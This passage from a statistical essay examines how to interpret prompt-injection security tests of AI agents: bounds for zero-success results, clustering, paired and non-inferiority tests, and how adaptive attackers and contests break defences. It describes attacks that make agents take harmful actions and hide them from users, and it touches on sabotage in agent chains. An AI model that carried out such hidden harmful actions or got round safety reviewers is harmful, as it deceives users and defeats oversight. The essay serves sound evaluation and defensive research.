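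*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "false certification" for a test that finds no harmful outputs from a system that does produce them. If the system's true rate of harmful outputs were 0.1%, this would happen 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns detectors of machine-written text, calculates that an upper bound below 0.1% on the error rate requires at least 2,995 independent trials without an error. The tester must also choose the number of trials in advance, because deciding when to stop by looking at the results requires a different method.

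The 720 runs came from only 72 scenarios, so the calculation can also be done by scenario. No scenario produced a success in any of its ten runs, or 0 out of 72. The same formula with n = 72 gives about 4.1%.

| Unit counted | Result | Upper bound | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0 of 720 | 0.42% | If the same 72 scenarios were run again, how often would a run succeed on average? |
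| Scenarios | 0 of 72 | 4.1% | In what share of similar scenarios would at least one of ten runs succeed? |

The 0.42% bound holds for the 72 scenarios even if some are more dangerous than others, because the chance of seeing no successes is never greater when success probabilities differ between scenarios than when every scenario has the average probability. The bound does require the runs of each scenario to be independent of one another, and they might not be if, for example, the provider stored and reused earlier responses.

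The 4.1% bound is safer for claims about other scenarios. If 4% of a large population of attacks succeed every time and the rest never do, a random sample of 72 would miss all the successful ones about 5% of the time, and running each of the 72 a thousand times would not reveal them. Combining the three Claude models gives 0 successes in 2,160 runs and a run-based bound of 0.14%, but this does not help much because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

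*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that its evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components or on their 54 finer subdivisions. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9% when counting components and 5.4% when counting subdivisions. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components, using a tolerance of 20% set beforehand.

The August test may have had even fewer than 72 independent items. If Trajectory Labs had produced the scenarios by varying 12 basic attacks, and all variants of an attack tended to succeed or fail together, the sample would be closer to 12 independent items and the bound would be about 22%. The post does not describe how the scenarios are related. It divides them into tasks where tools return text and tasks where the agent works a browser through screenshots, and success rates differed between the two. The bound for browser tasks alone would be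 weaker, at about 8% if they made up half of the scenarios.

### How much ten runs are worth

Clustering is the tendency of runs of the same scenario to give the same result. The intraclass correlation, r, measures its strength. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes r as the proportion of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Ten runs of one scenario are as informative as single runs of ten scenarios if r is 0, but if r is 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result, so nine of the ten add no information.

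The effect on an interval follows from the variance of a sum. Let v be the variance of a single run's result, with m runs per scenario. Adding up the m runs gives m variance terms, each equal to v, and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to rv. The total is

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the runs were independent, the total would be mv. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish developed for surveys that interview people in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies it to language models. The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect, and an interval widens by roughly the square root of the design effect.

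With ten runs per scenario and a within-scenario correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 720 runs provide about as much information as 131 independent runs. The Wilson interval for Codex in Auto-review widens from 4.3%–7.8% to about 2.9%–11.2%.

Nobody outside the test can calculate r for the August results, because Anthropic did not publish the number of successes for each scenario. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but repeated outputs from a language model can be at least that strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models were judging text, and the correlations may be different for attacks on agents.

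As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit equal to the number of scenarios divided by r. With 72 scenarios and r = 0.5, that limit is 144. Doubling the August test to 20 runs per scenario would have raised the effective sample size only from 131 to 137, while spreading the original 720 runs over 144 scenarios, five runs each, would have raised it to 240. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, therefore recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the correlation, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems. Writing new attack scenarios takes more work than rerunning existing ones, but reruns cannot replace them. Repetition is still necessary to measure how often persistent attackers succeed.

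### Intervals that keep each scenario together

The simplest way to handle clustering is to average the runs within each scenario and treat the averages as the data. *scBench* (2026), a biology benchmark for agents, runs each of its 394 tasks three times and calculates its intervals from the 394 averages. The sample size is then the number of tasks, regardless of how many times each one is run.

With this method, the 95% interval for the Codex result depends on how the 42 successes were spread across scenarios, which the published rate of 5.83% does not show. If they came from only five scenarios, with attacks succeeding in all ten runs of four scenarios and two runs of the fifth, the interval would be 0.4% to 11.3%. If 42 scenarios had one success each, it would be 4.7% to 7.0%.

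When scenarios are related, the analysis also needs to group their averages. Miller describes a clustered standard error for this. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was just over three times the ordinary one.

The cluster bootstrap builds an interval by resampling. For the August test, the steps would be:

1. Put the ten results for each scenario in one group.
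2. Draw 72 groups at random, returning each group after it is drawn, so that some scenarios appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the attack success rate for this new collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 rates and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If several scenarios share a task, the tester should resample by task, keeping all of a task's attacks together. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for tool-using agents, uses this procedure.

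The cluster bootstrap requires no estimate of r, but it can only resample observed results. If all 720 runs failed, every resample contains 720 failures, and the interval is 0% to 0%. If the two successes under bypassPermissions came from different scenarios, about 13% of resamples would contain neither, so the interval would still start at zero even though attacks had succeeded. Averaging within scenarios also gives an interval of zero width when every run fails.

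In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals and clustered standard errors both performed poorly on small samples. The only method that worked at every sample size they tried was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. Later papers develop related models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) estimates performance on each prompt and across all prompts together. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) is designed for a handful of runs per task and gives intervals for the chance of at least one success in k attempts. These models can give an upper limit when no attack succeeds, but that limit depends partly on the prior. A report that uses one should state the prior and also give the simple 0-of-72 bound.

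### The fixed test and the wider population

The 0.42% and 4.1% bounds differ in the same way as NIST's benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (on similar questions). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) shows that the two need different calculations. The point estimates may be identical, but the intervals should differ. On a fixed set, the only uncertainty is how the model will behave when given the same questions again, while for the wider population of similar questions, the choice of questions adds to the uncertainty.

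If four scenarios always succeeded against Codex and nearly all the others never did, repeating the same 72 scenarios would give almost the same success rate, so the interval for that fixed set would be narrow. The interval for similar scenarios in general would still be 0.4% to 11.3%, as above. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication.

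To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version for attacks on one configuration, the probability p that a run of scenario j succeeds is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + u_j

Here c describes how vulnerable the configuration is overall, and u_j describes how much easier or harder scenario j is for the attacker than average. The model assumes that the u values come from a bell curve centred on zero. Software uses all the runs to estimate c and the width of that curve, then averages p over the curve to estimate the success rate on similar scenarios, including ones nobody has run.

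On NIST's benchmark data, this approach usually gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set their results varied less from run to run and more from question to question. Extra runs of the same questions would therefore add less information on that set.

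The narrower intervals depend on the added assumptions. A bell curve may describe attacks poorly if most never work and a few almost always do. NIST notes that there are some ways to check the models' assumptions, but with two or three successes a tester has little data to check them against. With no successes at all, the standard method of fitting the model pushes c towards minus infinity and gives no useful interval. Mixed models are better suited to the Codex results than to the zeros for Claude Code, but someone would need to publish the Codex results by scenario.

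### What five runs can prove

Rehberger's attack on auto mode is the opposite case, with few runs and many successes. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, his best version succeeded in four of five runs, and the other two versions each succeeded in three of five. The exact 95% interval is about 28% to 99.5% for four successes in five runs and about 15% to 95% for three.

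These intervals are far too wide to tell whether the attack usually works, but they do rule out a fluke. If the best version succeeded only 5% of the time, four or more successes would occur in about one in 33,000 sets of five runs. Picking the best of three versions after seeing the results makes that version look better than it is. Widening the interval to account for this reduces the lower limit from 28% to about 21%, which is still a serious risk for anyone the attacker targets.

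One genuine success disproves the claim that no attack works, but failures are much weaker evidence for it. If all five runs had failed, the upper bound on that attack's success rate would still have been 45%, and the result would have been no evidence about other attacks.

A minimum sample size can hide useful evidence. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is sensible for average scores, but a security report should include any reproducible attack success, however few the runs, and give the raw count, not just a percentage.

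### Attacks outside the sample

All these methods assume that the tested scenarios resemble a random sample from some population. Trajectory Labs did not draw its scenarios at random from the attacks that users face. At best, the 72 scenarios represent other attacks the same people might have produced in the same way. The 4.1% bound applies to that population, and Rehberger's attack was outside it.

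The interval also does not account for changes in the test itself. Renaming tools in the tests by Karamchandani and colleagues changed some success rates by more than 11 points, while the Wilson interval for Codex, assuming independent runs, is only about 3.5 points wide. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* suggests treating alternative presentations, such as different prompt templates, as a sample so that their effect can be estimated. A tester could do the same with tool names. The result would cover variations like those in the sample, but these runs cannot provide a limit on the success rate of a kind of attack that nobody included.

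## How many attacks are needed to tell two configurations apart

When two equally secure configurations face the same attacks, one will usually score a little better by luck. A significance test calculates the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the configurations were equally secure. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if the p-value is at most 5%.

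A small test can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually plan for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 20% risk of missing the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, reads these conventions as a judgement that false alarms are the worse error, and notes that researchers who worry more about misses may use a level above 5%. The 5% level suits a vendor claiming that its agent is more secure, but a security team checking that an update has not weakened its agent has more reason to worry about a miss.

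### The sample-size formula

Suppose the true attack success rates are p₁ and p₂, and a tester makes n independent attacks on each configuration. The gap between the two observed rates has a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level treats an observed gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

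n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Independent attacks per configuration | Scenarios, if each is run ten times | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 212 | 2,120 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 | 322 | 3,220 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 | about 2,570 | about 25,700 |

The last two columns adjust for clustering, using the within-scenario correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier and a design effect of 5.5. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different formula for medical trials, which raises the first two sample sizes to 388 and 588.

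Halving the gap between two attack success rates quadruples the number of attacks needed to detect it, if the variance stays the same. The gap in the last row is a sixth of the gap in the row above, which alone would require 36 times as many attacks. The variance is lower for rates near zero, so the increase is only about eightfold. As agents improve and attack success rates approach zero, more attacks are therefore needed to tell two configurations apart.

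The tester has to choose p₁ and p₂ before the test. Hickey and colleagues recommend planning around the smallest difference that would matter to patients, and say that a statistician cannot decide what that is. For agents, the decision belongs to whoever a successful attack would harm. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap cannot replace this choice because, as Gan explains, the result largely restates the p-value.

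At a correlation of 0.5, the August test's effective sample size is about 131 runs per configuration. With that sample size, an unpaired test would have only about a 26% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 2%. The observed gap would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would exaggerate the true gap of 3 points.

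Even a carefully planned test may be too small if the planners underestimate the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Reducing the true standard error to the reported value would take roughly three to six times as many attacks.

### More scenarios or more repeats

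At a within-scenario correlation of 0.5, telling a 5% attack success rate from a 2% rate takes 585 scenarios run once each or 322 run ten times each. Running each scenario ten times means writing 45% fewer scenarios but doing 5.5 times as many runs. Even with unlimited repeats, about 293 scenarios would be needed.

Real attacks on agents suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, gives results both by attempt and by scenario. In a test of 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each, 3.70% of attempts (about 48) succeeded without safeguards, all in 11 scenarios. However those successes are divided among the 11, the correlation is between roughly 0.36 and 0.83. In another test, the model operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios,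 with 200 attempts at each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so as evidence about other scenarios the result amounts to one breach in 14.

There is a good case for repeats, though. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on ordinary benchmarks. When both models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models tested on separate questions must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Using the same questions for both reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

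Miller gives a sample-size formula that covers both kinds of noise when two configurations face the same scenarios:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true gap, K is the number of runs per scenario and σ² is the variance between runs of the same scenario. ω² measures how much the gap between the configurations varies from scenario to scenario, and repeats do not reduce it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would reduce it to about 6.6.

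Repeats are therefore most useful when the configurations are similar, such as one agent before and after a small change, because ω² is then likely to be small. If some attacks nearly always work on one product and never on the other, ω² is large and the tester needs new scenarios.

### Counting only the disagreements

A paired comparison tests both configurations on the same scenarios and counts those where the results differ. Let b be the number of scenarios in which the attack succeeds only against the first configuration, and c the number in which it succeeds only against the second. The test ignores scenarios with the same result for both. If the configurations are equally secure, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c. This is McNemar's exact test, which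 *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, uses on matched examples.

The number of disagreements can determine whether a result is significant. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports tests on 20 scenarios with the planted instruction at different positions. The attack succeeded in 12 scenarios at the first position and 4 at the second. The paper treats these as separate samples and reports p = 0.023. A paired test would give p = 0.008 if the 4 scenarios were all among the 12, and p = 0.077 if none were.

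A large improvement on a small test can still be due to chance. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, has 35 scenarios with planted instructions, so each scenario moves a score by 2.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction in 11 scenarios and Sonnet 4.6 in 4, while GPT-4o followed it in 5 and GPT-4.1 in 1. The benchmark's documentation concludes that both vendors "improved dramatically". However, Sonnet 4.6 failed at least 2 scenarios that Sonnet 4 had passed, so the most favourable split for it is 9 scenarios improved and 2 worsened, which gives p = 0.065. The most favourable split for GPT-4.1 is 4 improved and none worsened, which gives p = 0.125. Both improvements may well be real, but 35 scenarios are too few to establish either.

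In Anthropic's much larger paired comparison, auto mode judged the same commands as 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic published the totals and the disagreements, and the other two counts can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The difference in blocking rates is (800 − 6) / 1,053, or 75.4 percentage points. With n pairs, its standard error is

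√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a 95% interval of 72.7 to 78.1 points. Ignoring the pairing would give almost the same interval, 72.6 to 78.2, because testers and auto mode agreed on what to block only slightly more often than they would by chance.

That interval treats the 1,053 results as independent, which they may not be. The testers were different people, but the same classifier evaluated every command and would probably make the same decision when a command was repeated. Anthropic's post does not give the number of distinct commands. Suppose there were nine, shown equally often, and auto mode always blocked eight and always allowed one. It would have blocked 936 times, one fewer than the reported 937. The sample would then be nine commands, and the exact 95% interval for auto mode's blocking rate on similar commands would run from 52% to 99.7%.

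The choice of commands also affects how many threats people miss. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 64.7% of cases in which a familiar-looking script, npm run analyze, hid data theft. Players were under time pressure, and about a third of the commands were threats, so the game does not estimate miss rates in real work.

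The testers in Anthropic's experiment also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, so its advantage grew from about 72 to 84 percentage points. A different mix of plainly dangerous commands seems very unlikely to reverse a gap this large, but the margin of error of under 3 points either way is too narrow for a claim about commands in general.

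### The August 2026 differences

In auto mode, no attack succeeded against any Claude model. Every scenario with at least one success against Codex is therefore a disagreement in Claude Code's favour. The number of such scenarios, k, determines the result of a sign test, which counts only which configuration did better in each scenario:

p = 2 × (1/2)^k

The 42 successful runs against Codex in Auto-review fell in at least 5 scenarios and at most 42.

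| Scenarios with a success against Codex | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.001 |
| 42 | less than one in a trillion |

The difference is statistically significant unless all 42 successes fell in just five scenarios. In the browser test on Opus 5, a similar number of successes were spread across 11 scenarios, so a wider spread seems likely here too. Even if only five scenarios were involved, 42 successes in 50 runs against zero in 50 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the only uncertainty would be whether the difference holds for other attacks of the same kind.

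The comparison probably found a real difference, but readers should be able to check this for themselves. Publishing the number of successes for each scenario would let them do so without revealing any of the attacks. They would also need to know which scenarios, if any, were variants of the same attack.

Codex's attack success rate in Full Access, 19.03%, clearly differs from Claude Code's in auto mode. The 137 successful runs must cover at least 14 scenarios, so p is at most about 0.0001. Comparing Codex with Claude Code in bypassPermissions is fairer, because both products lack their reviewers in those modes. If two attacks succeeded in bypassPermissions, both against the same Claude model and in scenarios where no attack on Codex succeeded, the split would be 14 to 2 and p would be about 0.004.

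The published 0.09% for bypassPermissions appears to mean two successes in 2,160 runs. Two successes would be 0.093%, one would be 0.05%, and three would be 0.14%. If the average covered one, two, four or five models, no whole number of successes would round to 0.09%.

Auto mode therefore prevented at most two attacks from succeeding. A 2 to 0 split gives p = 0.5, so the test cannot show that auto mode helped. With a starting success rate this low, detecting the benefit of even a perfect safeguard with 80% power would take about 8,500 independent attacks.

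The system card's browser test, which used a different product, Claude Cowork, provides better evidence for auto mode. Attacks breached Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode (p ≈ 0.001). For Mythos 5, the number of breached scenarios fell from 71 to zero. However, for the runs without safeguards, Anthropic also switched off the detectors of planted instructions that are always on for Claude Cowork users. The result therefore measures the combined effect of all the safeguards and overstates what a user gains by turning on auto mode.

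### Many comparisons and close rankings

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A security report that covers several models, permission modes and types of task can easily contain ten comparisons.

Holm's method limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. For ten tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. If the comparison of Claude Code with Codex in Auto-review had the smallest p-value of ten, that value would have to be at most 0.005 to count as significant, and the successful attacks on Codex would have to cover at least nine scenarios instead of six.

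The correction must include every comparison the analyst made, even those left out of the report (Chandrahas, 2026, *evalci*). Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores for nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction three of the eight gaps between neighbours (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Only the overall scores were public, so he could not pair the results by question, which might have separated more of the models.

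Security tests are usually much smaller, and the top configurations often have closer scores. Anthropic's system card reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Opus 5 ranked first, with a 2.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Mythos 5 followed at 2.6% and Fable 5 at 2.8%, according to The Decoder. If every scenario has equal weight, the gap between first and second place is about a sixth of one scenario. An unpaired test would need about 9,800 independent scenarios to tell 2.0% from 2.6%, and about 5,700 to tell 2.0% from 2.8%.

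The data therefore do not support ranking the three Claude models. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 20.0%, is large enough that an unpaired test needs only about 44 independent scenarios to detect it. The benchmark has 28, which is not far short.

The same system card shows how unstable small differences are. In the screen-based test, adding detectors to Opus 5 without extended thinking raised the attack success rate from 0.39% to 0.43%, or one extra success in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic rightly calls this indistinguishable from noise. In a coding test, adding detectors to Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of breached scenarios from 8 to 11 out of 40. The tables still show the best score in bold, with a note that the formatting ignores the margin of error.

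Larger tests can reveal differences between agents that smaller tests miss. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) automatically generated tasks for agents that manage computer networks. The agents' confidence intervals overlapped by up to 85% with small benchmarks but did not overlap with more than 4,000 tasks. Overlap is only a rough guide, because a difference can be significant even when two 95% intervals overlap slightly. A report should give a confidence interval for each difference it relies on and list configurations as tied when the data are not enough to tell them apart.

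### Showing that a configuration is no less secure

Developers often need to show only that one configuration is no less secure than another, for example when they switch to a cheaper model or a new version. A non-significant difference does not establish this, since the test may have been too small to detect a real one. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) makes this mistake in a study of sabotage in chains of coding agents. When the chain ended with an agent that corrected errors, none of the differences between sabotaged and normal runs was significant after Holm's correction. The paper takes this as confirmation that the last agent neutralised the attack "in a statistical sense". Holm's correction makes real differences harder to detect, so it cannot strengthen a claim that there are none.

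A non-inferiority test supports such a claim properly. The tester first sets a margin, the largest increase in the attack success rate that would be acceptable. The new configuration passes if the whole 95% interval for the increase lies below the margin. If both configurations have the same true rate p and the margin is d, the number of independent attacks needed per configuration for 80% power is

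n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

At a true attack success rate of 5%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,860 attacks and a margin of 1 point about 7,500. The tester must fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could widen it to fit them. The margin also has to suit the starting rate. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable at 20%, but at 0.1% it would allow attacks to succeed about twenty times as often.

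Results can support a claim of this kind even when neither configuration is breached, although a test for differences would find none. In auto mode, neither Sonnet 5 nor Fable 5 was breached in any of the 72 scenarios. The upper end of the exact 95% interval for 0 of 72 is 5.0%, so the results support the claim that, on similar scenarios, the share of scenarios breached within ten runs is at most 5 percentage points higher for Sonnet 5 than for Fable 5. With 20 scenarios, the limit would be 17 points, which is too loose for most purposes.

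Anthropic tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer" than an average user. This is a non-inferiority claim, but the post gives no margin. The experiment with the testers would satisfy any sensible margin for the commands it used. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to assess because the post does not give the number of sessions, which a reader would need to calculate an interval, and because people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

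*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its margins in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. A tester could apply the same check to security tests by running one agent configuration twice under different labels. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between the two runs, its intervals are too narrow for comparing real products.

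## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

A confidence interval covers only attacks like the tested ones, and a real attacker has no reason to stick to those. An attacker who studies a defence drops the attacks it blocks and refines those that nearly succeed, so the attacks a product will face depend partly on its defences. Attacks collected before the defence existed come from a different population, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate for that population more precise.

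A fixed-set test replays attacks written in advance and measures their average success rate. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the configuration responds and revises the attack. This estimates the chance that an attacker finds at least one attack that works with a given amount of effort, which is closer to a maximum than to an average.

### How much adaptation changes the result

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute compared known and newly written attacks on an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The institutes' red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed the new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace. On the remaining tasks, the strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, against the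 same agent. The 81% cannot come from fitting the attack to those tasks, because the red team had not practised on them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past each of eight defences more than half the time. They used 100 test cases and two small models that are now old, and they assumed an attacker who can inspect the internals of the model and the defence. One of the defences, a detector, flagged 61% of the original attacks. After the researchers optimised the attacks against it, it flagged 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

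On the second agent, built on Llama3-8B, ordinary attacks succeeded 9% of the time with no defence, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time with each defence in place. Because the two figures come from different attackers, they don't show that the defences made the agent weaker. Only an adaptive attack on the undefended agent would show how much the defences helped.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest test of this kind. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. For two defences that emphasise the user's task in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% with AgentDojo's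 stock attacks to over 95% with the team's attacks. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Among the detectors, the filter PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested each one largely as in its original paper.

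He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran the same tests on several defences. They took the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence and averaged these rates across defences. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that rise probably comes from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones were too resource-intensive to run on that many, so they ran on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

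The gap between fixed-set and adaptive breach rates can be much smaller on a recent, well-defended model. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. A stock attack breached four of them, and the best of four adaptive attackers breached six, after up to 529 attempts per scenario. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the stock attack breached 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker more than 80%. No standard factor therefore converts a fixed-set rate into an adaptive one. The attackers used fairly small open models, and a stronger model or a skilled person might have done better against Haiku.

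### Learning or just trying again

An adaptive attacker makes many attempts, so some of its advantage may come from repetition rather than adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the two effects. In its benchmark of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees how the defender responded to each earlier attempt, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

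| Defender | Success counting only round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each row covers 315 contests. (In an earlier conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the last column.) The table alone does not show that the attackers learned anything. An attacker with no memory and a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would win about 7% of 15-round contests, and would have about a 20% chance of winning none of 315 first rounds.

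The better evidence is a separate experiment on three scenarios, in which every attacker had 15 attempts per contest. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that could not won none of 36, despite 540 attempts in total. On those scenarios, the attackers needed to see their earlier attempts to win.

In another experiment, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. A real attacker can often avoid this by sending each attempt to a new session, so a report should state whether the defender could remember earlier attempts. It should also show whether the success rate had levelled off by the last round. In this experiment it was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to limit costs.

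### When attackers choose their own targets

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is a public contest in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan runs it with AI companies and the US and UK institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

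These percentages are hard to interpret because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and when to stop. They also saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and neither is the chance that a randomly chosen attack works.

An attack success rate can depend more on what attackers do after their first success than on how hard that success was to achieve. Suppose two models are each first breached on the 500th attempt. On the first model, the attacker then stops, and the rate is 0.2%. On the second, the attacker sends 49 reworded copies of the successful attack, which all work, and the rate is 50 out of 549, or 9.1%. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so reworded copies counted as additional successes. One participant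 contributed 63 successful attacks that were minor variations on a single template, and successes against some models rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely.

The contest's ranking of the models is more credible than its success rates because participants saw the models under random false names, most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the models themselves, but they caution against treating the success rates as measures of security in real use.

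That conclusion seems right for the two extremes. Participants breached Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus 4.5 in 13. Rewording an attack cannot inflate a count of scenarios, and Gemini received only about 60% more attempts. The ranking is less reliable for models that are close together. Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its screen, which were Gemini's worst. The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow to be relied on for close rankings. Its interval for tool-use scenarios, 4.68% to 4.96%, treats attempts as independent, although a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

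The prize money is also part of the attackers' budget. The contest offered $40,000, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched Arena offers $300,000. If the larger prize attracts more skilled people or keeps them working longer, rates from the two contests will not be comparable, even for the same model.

The contest's firmest result, which doesn't rely on a percentage, is that attackers succeeded against every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for finding what dedicated attackers can do to models that already resist known attacks.

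### Attacks developed on another model

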